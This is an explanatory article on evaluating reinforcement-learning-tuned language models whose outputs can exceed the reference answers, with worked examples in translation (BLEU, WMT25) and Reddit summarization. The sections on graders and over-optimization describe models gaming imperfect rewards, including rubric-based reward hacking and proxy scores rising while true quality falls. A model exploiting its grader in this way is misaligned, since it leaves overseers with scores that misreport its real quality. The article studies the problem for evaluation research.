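# Evaluating Reinforcement-Learning-Tuned Models When Outputs Can Exceed Every Training Example

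## How reinforcement learning changes what a test set can measure

Given a prompt, a language model computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, selects one, and repeats until the output is complete. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and then tune it for uses such as translation, programming or answering questions. They have long measured the result with a held-out test set, which is a set of prompts and reference answers that they keep out of training. A person usually wrote each reference answer, and the model scores higher the closer its outputs come to these answers.

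This works well when the purpose of tuning is to reproduce human answers. Reinforcement learning has a different purpose, and a model tuned with it can produce outputs better than any reference answer in the test. When it does, a score for closeness to the reference answers no longer measures quality.

### Imitation training and RL tuning

Imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts a model until it assigns high probability to example answers to a set of prompts. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) writes the quantity that training minimizes as a constant fixed by the data plus a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers is from the distribution in the data. A perfectly trained model would therefore give each answer, including the weak ones, as often as it appears in the examples.

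In reinforcement-learning tuning (RL tuning), the model produces its own outputs. A program, a person or another model gives each output a number, the reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The objective is the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over the outputs y that the model produces for a prompt x. It does not require an example answer. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write programs using both an imitation loss and expected reward. The imitation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to a reference program, word by word. The reward is +1.0 for any program that passes all its tests and −1.0 for any that does not compile, regardless of how closely its text matches the reference.

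Imitation gives a model examples only of what to do, while RL tuning lowers the probability of poor outputs that the model would otherwise produce. Solway (2024) stresses this difference in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*. RL tuning does not guarantee a better model, though. In Solway's summarization experiments, simple clean-up of the imitation-trained model's outputs closed the gap with the RL-tuned model.

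Suppose the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for any other. Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update, which raises expected reward while staying close to the current model, multiplies the probability of every good answer by one factor and the probability of every other answer by a smaller factor. After many such updates, the model hardly ever gives an unrewarded answer, even one that most people would give.

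### The price of departing from human answers

A test can compare a model with reference answers in two ways. It can compute the probability the model assigns to the reference, or it can have the model answer and measure how much the answer overlaps with the reference, from shared words to an exact match.

Take probability first. Let p(y) be the share of human writers who would give answer y to some prompt, and q(y) the model's probability for it. The test loss is the average of −ln q(y) over held-out human answers; lower is better, and the unit is the nat. With enough answers it approaches

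−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), is the entropy of the human answers, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect copy. The second, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)], is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the human writers. By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Since ln t ≤ t − 1, −KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which cannot exceed zero.

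So the model that copies the human distribution exactly has the lowest possible loss, and any other model's loss is higher by the KL divergence. The formula doesn't account for quality, so it penalizes a model for differing from people in the same way whether its answers are better or worse than theirs.

Here is an example with two possible answers, where human writers give the good one 20% of the time and the mediocre one 80%:

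| Model | Gives the good answer | Test loss (nats) | Matches the paired reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse than the writers | 5% | 0.64 | 77% |
| Perfect imitator | 20% | 0.50 | 68% |
| RL-tuned | 95% | 2.41 | 23% |
| Always good | 100% | infinite | 20% |

The RL-tuned model's loss is almost five times the imitator's. Nearly all of that loss comes from the mediocre references, to which the model assigns a probability of only 5%. The model in the first row gives the good answer only a quarter as often as the human writers do, yet its loss is much lower than the RL-tuned model's. Exact matching is no better, because a model that gives the mediocre answer every time would get the top score, 80%.

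Go is a clear real example because the result of a game shows which player is better. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares a network trained to predict human experts' moves with AlphaGo Zero, which was trained purely by reinforcement learning from games against itself. On positions from professional games, the first network's top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, and AlphaGo Zero's matched 49.0% of the time. AlphaGo Zero still beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. An earlier program, AlphaGo, played Move 37 in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the chance of that move as 1 in 10,000, which the professional Fan Hui, on Google Arts & Culture, explains as the chance that a human player would choose it. A test that used professionals'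 moves as its answer key would almost certainly have marked Move 37 wrong.

Language models show a similar drift away from human answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured the probability that models assign to the responses of about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Tuned models predicted these responses less well than the untuned models they came from in almost every comparison. The effect is small, averaging 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models, but for instruction-tuned models it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of the Qwen family. Tuning in these models includes imitation training as well as RL, so the result cannot be attributed to RL alone.

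The drift also depends on the task. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of untuned and tuned models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining and other games of several rounds, the untuned models predicted people better by nearly 10 to 1. In one-shot textbook games, the tuned models predicted better. We would expect this from the formula, because where people already choose what tuning favors, shifting a model toward that choice reduces its accuracy only slightly or even improves it.

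A high loss is therefore no proof of quality, since bad answers raise it, and so does settling on one of several equally good phrasings. A low loss also proves little, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed for image models. If an excellent model is mixed with pure noise so that 99% of the outputs are noise, the loss rises by at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats, while losses for even small images can differ between models by thousands of nats. An increase of 4.61 nats would be enormous for a one-word answer, so the argument applies only to long outputs, which are what people now ask of language models. In summarization, too, log-probability stopped matching readers' preferences once models improved.

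### Three senses of exceeding the examples

In the weakest sense, an output exceeds the training examples if it is better than the reference answer paired with its prompt. A model can do this without reinforcement learning. In the example above, a perfect imitator will, by chance, give a good answer while the reference is mediocre on 16% of all prompts. The RL-tuned model does so on 76%. A grader can detect this only if it can tell which of two answers is better.

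A model can also outperform the best person in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as earning a higher average reward on the test prompts than every single expert who supplied examples. Imitation alone can sometimes achieve this. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to imitate chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay every player in the data. They did this by selecting the model's most probable move instead of sampling, which works like a majority vote and cancels the mistakes of individual players. Abreu and colleagues got the same effect with 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on examples from all 100 answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

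The vote helps only if the experts make different mistakes. In the two-answer example, most experts give the mediocre answer, so voting would make the imitator give it every time. RL tuning doesn't depend on the majority, provided the model produces the good answer often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

An output exceeds the training examples most strongly when it is correct on a question that no person had answered. AlphaGo Zero settled on corner sequences that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown. Abreu and colleagues built a modest version of this into their test, with questions that require two facts, where no single expert knew both. An open problem has no reference answer, so a test has to check the output itself.

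### Held-out prompts and held-out answers

Test sets still need held-out prompts, because a model can do well on the prompts it trained on and badly on new ones. But held-out answers fail as a standard of quality, and evaluators can easily compare models' outputs without them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), annotators made such a comparison between two models on held-out prompts about harmlessness. They preferred the RL-tuned model's output 62% of the time and the imitation-trained model's 5% of the time.

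Stored answers can still be used to check correctness when a problem has only one right answer. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 7, a model's final answer can be compared with 7, and the result doesn't depend on how elegant the solution is. This comparison is less reliable when the stored text is only one of many acceptable answers.

New prompts matter even more because of contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a well-known mathematics test. The model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, but never did so on a newly released test. Contamination had misled researchers about the effects of RL, because even random rewards appeared to improve the model on MATH-500. On freshly generated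 arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains.

Contamination during RL tuning is harder to detect because detectors usually look for text to which a model assigns suspiciously high probability, and RL does not train a model to assign high probability to stored text. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) put test problems into RL tuning and found that existing detectors did little better than guessing. Their method, which asks the model for a second, different solution and checks whether its reasoning departs from the first, did better. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, also report that probability is an unreliable signal and use the model's internal activity instead. Testing on prompts written after training ended remains a simpler safeguard.

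### Graders, and what happens when a model trains against one

Without reference answers, the evaluation depends on the grader, which is the metric, program, person or model that assigns the score. On a verifiable task, a program can check whether an output meets a stated requirement. If the output is code, the program usually does this by running it. An open-ended task, such as giving advice or writing a story, has many acceptable outputs, and no program can measure their quality definitively.

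A grader can err by accepting a bad output (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) defines the false positive rate in the usual way, as the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. False negatives matter more as models improve, because a grader with a fixed idea of the right answer will reject some good outputs merely for being unfamiliar. False positives matter more when the score is also the reward, because RL tuning then trains the model to produce more of the bad outputs that the grader accepts.

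*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model has three possible outputs, with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and an imperfect grader scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before tuning, the grader looks sound because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third is rare. A model tuned to get the highest score gives the third output every time, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

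This is over-optimization, which means raising a proxy score so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues. They tuned models against a reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer, and used a second, fixed reward model in place of the people. True reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also account for the amount of data. With M human comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}. More tuning stops helping once K passes the logarithm of M, and more data helps very slowly, since doubling the gain requires raising M to about its fourth power.

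The same curve appears with current methods for open-ended tasks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A model judge (a language model used as a grader) set the reward using a rubric, a written list of criteria for each question. Every 20 steps, this training judge and a stronger judge graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge also makes errors, but a constant bias could not explain why its score fell while the other rose.

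Reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task, can occur even when the grader applies its criteria correctly. A stronger judge during training may therefore not be enough if the criteria are incomplete. In one run described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leading models using the rubric preferred the tuned model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded coverage but did much less to penalize wordiness and factual drift.

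The nine cases are ordered by what the grader can use to judge an output. Translation and summarization, which were long graded against reference answers, come first. The next four are cases where a program can check at least part of the work: database queries, short programs, software repairs, and new algorithms and proofs. New algorithms and proofs may have no reference answer at all. Chat, health advice, and professional work and fiction come last because people or other models have to judge their quality.

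## Translation judged by word overlap with a reference

Translation is one of the oldest cases of testing systems by how closely their outputs resemble human work. Researchers compare systems by counting the words and phrases that their outputs share with a human translator's version. The most popular score of this kind is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. ROUGE is a similar score for summaries.

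### How BLEU is computed

BLEU counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4. For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The count is clipped, so each n-gram is credited at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output that only repeated the word "the" would have a perfect p₁ against any reference containing that word.

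Precision alone would favor very short outputs, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

and many papers multiply it by 100. BLEU normally pools the counts over a whole test set, but one sentence is enough to show the arithmetic. Take the reference "the minister did not resign after the vote on Tuesday" and two translations:

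| | "the minister did resign after the vote on Tuesday" | "the minister stayed in office after the vote on Tuesday" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single words (p₁) | 9/9 | 7/10 |
| Two-word runs (p₂) | 7/8 | 5/9 |
| Three-word runs (p₃) | 5/7 | 3/8 |
| Four-word runs (p₄) | 3/6 | 2/7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.89 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The first translation drops one word, which reverses the meaning. The second is correct but scores much lower because it words "did not resign" differently. No output can score higher than an exact copy of the reference, so BLEU cannot show that a translation is better than the reference.

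Over thousands of sentences some of these errors cancel out, and BLEU can separate a poor system from a decent one, but it is much less useful for comparing good systems. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) cites a reanalysis of a 2019 translation contest. When only the top few systems were included, the correlation between human ratings and almost every automatic score fell to zero or below, and BLEU was among the worst.

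### Google's experiment with a BLEU-like reward

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a model to imitate human translations and then tuned it by RL with word overlap as the reward. They used a variant of BLEU called GLEU, because BLEU works badly on single sentences. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, then computes the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output. The reward is the smaller share. In the example above, the wrong translation would earn 24/34, or 0.71, and the correct one 17/34, or 0.50, so if a model produced both, training would make the wrong one more likely.

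For English to French, the researchers compared a combination of eight imitation-trained models with a combination of eight that they had also tuned by RL. The tuning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Their average rating was 4.46 before RL and 4.44 after it. The researchers wrote that RL "barely improves the human impression" of quality, but the average rating fell slightly.

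Wu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match human judgments of quality. The experiment can't show how much each contributed. If the difference between a sentence's two ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the average difference over 500 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.045. That is more than twice the observed drop, so we can't conclude that RL made the translations worse. The researchers were doubtful enough to leave RL out of their later tests on Google's production data.

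Raters gave the human reference translations 4.82, well above the scores for either set of models. So word overlap had stopped reliably indicating improvement while the model's translations were still worse, on average, than the human ones.

### Replacing overlap with a learned metric

One response was to train a metric on human ratings. BLEURT, for example, is a neural network that takes a translation and its reference and predicts the score a person would give. It can detect that two different words mean nearly the same thing, so it should penalize a good paraphrase less than BLEU does.

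Shu and colleagues tested BLEURT as a reward for translation into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. The model produced ten candidate translations for each source sentence. Training then raised the model's own score for the candidate with the best BLEURT score relative to the candidate with the worst. They also tuned models the same way using a smoothed version of BLEU.

Tuning on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score in all four languages and lowered BLEU in three. The largest drop was for Japanese, where BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. Raters saw little difference between the tuned and untuned models' Japanese translations, though they should have noticed a drop that large if BLEU measured quality. They judged the tuned model better at conveying the meaning in 26% of comparisons and worse in 29%, with the rest tied. On coverage, which is how much of the source's content a translation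 keeps, they judged it better in 22% and worse in 20%.

Across the three language pairs that people rated, the BLEURT-tuned model won on coverage in 23% of comparisons with the untuned model and lost in 17%. The BLEU-tuned model did just as well, with 22% and 16%, although the paper presents the BLEURT result as a clear sign of improvement. Each pair of models was compared only 50 times per language, and the raters worked mainly from the reference because few of them could read the source. The results are good evidence that BLEU can fall a long way without an obvious loss of quality, but they only weakly support the claim that BLEURT was the better reward.

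The researchers also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU fell. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. But they found errors in BLEURT that leave room for reward hacking. For instance, two translations that differed only in a person's surname could get very different scores.

### The 2025 contest: first by machine, lower by hand

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest that shows how learned metrics perform on systems whose developers know those metrics well. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 results. Teams submitted 36 of the 60 systems, and the organizers added the other 24, including general-purpose language models. People rated translations for 16 language pairs.

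There were too many systems for people to rate them all, so the organizers first ranked them automatically. For most languages, they combined five scores: two from model judges given no reference, two from learned metrics that use a reference (MetricX and XCOMET), and one from CometKiwi, a learned metric that uses only the source and the translation. They put the scores on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights, and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the total number of systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the learned metrics work, they used only chrF++, which measures the overlap of short runs of characters and words with a reference.

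For the human ratings, annotators in most languages followed a protocol called Error Span Annotation. They highlighted each error, marked it as minor or major, and then scored the whole passage, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. Highlighting first makes annotators look closely before choosing a score. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators instead classified each error by type and severity, and a formula turned the errors into a score.

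Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They first trained it to imitate translations from several stronger models. They then tuned it by RL, generating a group of translations for each source text and favoring those that scored above the group's average. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the scores combined in the reward included a larger version of XCOMET and a model judge prompted in much the same way as the two judges in the automatic ranking. The model was therefore trained on scores closely related to three of the five later used to rank it.

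Human raters disagreed with the automatic ranking, though by very different amounts in different languages:

| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best system | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 78.5 |

The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all five of these. In eight of the language pairs that people scored from 0 to 100, it finished within 3.5 points of the best system, and it was statistically tied with the leaders in Italian and Korean. It was also the best of the small open models in 10 language pairs. The metrics therefore identified a strong system but greatly overstated its lead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall with human raters, although the automatic ranking put it ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT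 only in Bhojpuri.

The reward is a plausible cause, though Kocmi and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. Other systems also fell in the human ranking, and at least some of them had used metrics either in training or to choose among candidate translations. In August 2025, the organizers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic scores might favor systems that choose their outputs with such metrics. But nobody entered the same model tuned with and without the metrics, which would be needed to measure the effect.

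Egyptian Arabic probably has a different explanation. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and a metric that doesn't take the target language as an input will usually give high scores to fluent, accurate text in the wrong variety. Tuning on the same metrics would not correct this error.

### References that lose to the systems

The WMT25 organizers also had the human reference translations rated, without treating them as the standard. The references reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had a reference. In Russian, the reference scored 13 points below the best system.

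In Icelandic, by contrast, the reference beat the best system by about 10 points, and in Estonian by about 4. Professional translators wrote all the references, but different agencies did the work, and the translations did not get the repeated editing of a published book. Whether models have overtaken the references therefore depends on the language and the translator. An evaluator can find out by including the references among the translations that people rate, as WMT does.

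Kocmi and colleagues note that annotators may simply prefer a different style from the translator's, which could also explain part of the result. Counting errors can also give a correct but wooden translation the same score as an excellent one. For Serbian, a translation researcher reannotated 40 documents because the official error marks and scores were inconsistent. While marking errors, the researcher noticed that some passages were exceptionally idiomatic and marked those too. They made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation, around 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT, and 1% or less for several other systems. Gemini still came out ahead of the human translation overall, but the official ratings had probably undervalued the translator's work.

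### When overlap still carries information

WMT (2026) planned to rely less on automatic scores and references in its 2026 contest than it had in 2025. It would publish no preliminary automatic ranking, and people would rate all the submitted systems except obviously broken ones. Many language pairs would have no human reference.

Overlap scores did surprisingly well in the 2026 evaluation of metrics, however. Tencent's Hunyuan team reprints some of the results in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on its own translation models. They cover eight language pairs and measure how well each grader agreed with human raters, both on individual translations and on which systems were better:

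| Grader | What it does | Agreement on translations | Agreement on systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model judge, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF | Overlap of characters | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on word fragments | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| COMET22 | Learned metric with reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET XXL | Learned metric with reference | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Learned metric, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

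The best model judge beat everything else here, but chrF, a simple overlap metric, ranked systems better than three well-known learned metrics. One possible reason is that developers now tune their systems on learned metrics and hardly ever on chrF, so over-optimization has distorted chrF less. Another is that the learned metrics cover some languages poorly.

In the 2025 results, overlap gave some warning of a failure in Bhojpuri, while the combined metrics gave none of the failure in Egyptian Arabic. The automatic ranking for Bhojpuri used only overlap, and Shy-hunyuan-MT had the second-worst automatic score of the 18 systems that people also rated. Human raters put it last, with 1.7 out of 100. An output in the wrong language or variety shares few words with the reference, however fluent it is. Overlap was less helpful in Maasai, where it put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and raters put it sixth,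 although raters scored every translation into Maasai, including the human one, below 10.

Overlap can also work as a reward if the references are good enough. In *BLEUBERI* (2025), Chang, Kim and colleagues used BLEU to tune chat models, with answers from strong language models as the references. These models were competitive with ones tuned using reward models on four instruction-following tests, and human raters found the two groups' answers about equally good. BLEU agreed with people's preferences between chat answers about as well as strong reward models did.

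This is compatible with Google's disappointing result. In *BLEUBERI*, the references came from models stronger than those being trained, so moving toward them was usually an improvement. Overlap is informative when the reference is clearly better than the output, or when the output is so bad that it shares almost nothing with any acceptable translation. Once a model is about as good as whoever wrote the reference, the remaining differences are mostly in wording, and a higher score is only weak evidence of a better translation.

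Good references also help learned metrics. Kocmi and colleagues combined metrics that use references with metrics that don't, because the two types fail in different ways. Reference-based metrics usually agree better with human judgments when the references are good, while reference-free metrics are less affected by a poor reference.

### Human raters as the standard

All these comparisons treat human ratings as correct, but human raters often disagree. In the WMT25 contest, the correlation between annotators who had scored the same translations was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where some systems had failed completely and others had done well. It was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, where most systems were good, and lowest, at 0.17, for Maasai, where every system was very weak. Low agreement is a particular problem among strong systems, because raters have to detect small differences.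 The researcher who reannotated the Serbian documents found that the official annotators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors.

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) evaluated human annotators in the same way as metrics, by measuring how well each agreed with a separate set of human ratings. The best metrics often ranked level with the annotators or above them. The researchers advise caution about calling this human parity, but once a metric agrees with those ratings as well as another person does, further improvements in the metric become hard to detect.

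*Hy-MT3* gives a similar result for the Hunyuan team's own model judge, TransRubric. Ten annotators and the judge each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the team measured how often each agreed with an expert standard on which of two translations was better. The judge agreed 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators, who averaged 54.7%. The experts had built the standard by revising the annotators' scores, which should have favored the annotators. The team also reports that the judge's scores varied far less over ten runs than the scores of ten different people, but this is poor evidence of accuracy because a grader can make the same mistake every time.

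Individual ratings this noisy can't show whether a metric or a person is right about a particular translation. Averaging several raters reduces random error, and bilingual experts can catch mistakes that other raters miss. Human ratings are still necessary because a metric's agreement with people is an average over the systems in one contest, and it can be lower for a later system whose developers used the metric as a reward.

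## Summaries that readers preferred to the human references

Translation researchers used human ratings mainly to check automatic metrics. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI instead turned human judgments of summaries into the reward for tuning their models. Readers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones more than half the time. On the same summaries, ROUGE, the standard overlap score, did no better than chance at picking the one readers preferred.

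The texts were posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). These summaries were the human references. The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or word fragments) and held out about 5% of them. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

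The researchers first trained models to imitate the posters' summaries. About 80 contractors then read posts and chose the better of two summaries, which came from the models, the posters or simple baselines. The finished dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

A reward model learned from them to give a post x and a summary y a score, r(x, y). If the labeler preferred summary y₁ to summary y₀, the loss for that comparison is

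−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ converts the score difference into a predicted probability that the labeler prefers y₁. Equal scores give a prediction of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred summary leads by two points, the prediction is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred summaries relative to rejected ones.

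The conference version of the paper leaves out the minus sign. Minimizing the formula as printed would teach the model to score the preferred summary lower. The version that Stiennon and colleagues posted in February 2022 includes it. The original experiment must have used the correct sign, because its reward models matched labelers' choices much more often than chance.

The researchers then tuned the imitation-trained (supervised) model by RL, with the reward

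R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)].

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model being tuned assigns to the summary, π_SFT(y|x) is the supervised model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the tuned model's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the supervised model. With β at 0.05, the final 6.7-billion-parameter model had a divergence of 14 nats, which lowered its reward by an average of 0.7 points. This penalty was substantial, since a summary that leads another by 0.7 points has a predicted 67% chance of being preferred.

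The penalty discourages the model from settling on a single kind of summary. It also keeps the summaries similar to those in the comparisons, which the reward model scores more reliably.

### Results against the references

Labelers preferred the summaries of an RL-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, and those of an RL-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters about 70% of the time. They preferred a supervised model's summaries 43% of the time, though it was ten times larger than the smaller RL-tuned model. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win half of these comparisons, since its summaries would be as good as theirs on average. Both RL-tuned models exceeded that rate, and the supervised model fell below it.

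Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger RL-tuned model's summaries got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries the posters wrote. The biggest improvement was in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a reproduction of the experiment with open models of several sizes.

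Length explains part of the result. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the tuned models converged on the longest length allowed. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from the two sources and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. The larger model's preference rate fell from 70% to 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

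Which figure is more appropriate depends on how long a summary the reader wants. A longer summary can include more of the post, so some of the length effect is a gain in quality for a reader willing to read 48 tokens. The uncorrected 70% is too high for a reader who wants something shorter.

### Whether the models had exceeded people

The results show that the models could beat the summaries paired with the posts, but not that they could beat a skilled person trying to write the best possible summary. Posters wrote casually for other Reddit users and had never seen the labelers' instructions, while the models learned from thousands of judgments made under those instructions. OpenAI said the models had "likely not reached human-level performance" because better references were possible.

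Poor references were an even clearer problem in news. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the references are the highlights printed with each story. Labelers gave these highlights an average score of 5.54 out of 7 and the article's first three sentences 6.23. Adjusting for length reduced the score for the opening sentences to 5.68, which was still slightly higher. The researchers examined 20 cases where labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article.

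The labelers' judgments seem sound by the researchers' standard. In an earlier project, labelers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers considered mediocre, so this time the team trained the labelers closely and monitored their agreement. On a sample of summaries from a supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four points, respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. In the final comparisons with the references, labelers and researchers agreed 73% of the time.

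This agreement can't rule out a preference that labelers and researchers share, such as one for length. The experiment also doesn't establish that RL was necessary, because the team did not spend a similar budget on excellent human summaries and train a model to imitate them. Doing so would have cost too much.

Later models at least matched more careful human references. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students read nine anonymous summaries of each of 48 documents, five by people following written guidelines and four by language models. They chose Claude 3.5's summary as the best 17% of the time and each human summary 9% of the time on average; random choice would give 11%. On scales from 1 to 5, however, Claude's average lead over the human summaries was at most about 0.2 points.

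### What ROUGE measures

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced four versions of the Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, all of which count the units that a summary shares with human-written summaries. ROUGE-N counts runs of n words. Its recall is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, and its precision is the same as in BLEU. Many papers report F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

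One of the Reddit posts shows how little these counts can reveal. Its author is nervous about a first ever date, a bike ride to the beach, and wants to know what to bring and do. The poster's summary has 21 words and gives the impression of a first date after a three-year relationship. The supervised model's summary leaves out that this is a first date. The RL-tuned model's summary includes it, along with the cycling and the nerves. Counting the overlaps gives:

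| | Supervised model | RL-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference words matched (ROUGE-1 recall) | 11/21 | 11/21 |
| Output words matched (ROUGE-1 precision) | 11/25 | 11/28 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Reference two-word runs matched (ROUGE-2 recall) | 3/20 | 4/20 |

The supervised model's summary scores higher on single words because it is shorter, and the RL-tuned model's scores higher on word pairs because it contains "what to do". Mentioning the cycling doesn't raise any of these scores because the reference doesn't mention it.

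Even good human summaries match each other poorly. *References Matter* scored human summaries against others of the same document and found an average ROUGE-L between 25 and 29 out of 100 on three datasets. The paper also ranked summarization systems repeatedly, each time picking a random reference for each document. The resulting ROUGE rankings had very weak to moderate correlations with each other, so a different choice of reference could easily change which system came first. Yet 79% of the recent summarization papers it surveyed used ROUGE.

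### How ROUGE lost its signal

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often different graders agreed with a labeler on the better of two summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a grader could not succeed simply by recognizing the better model. These are the results for the models with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Grader | Supervised model's summaries | RL-tuned model's summaries |
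| --- | --- | --- |
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Supervised model's log-probability | 54.3% | 47.3% |

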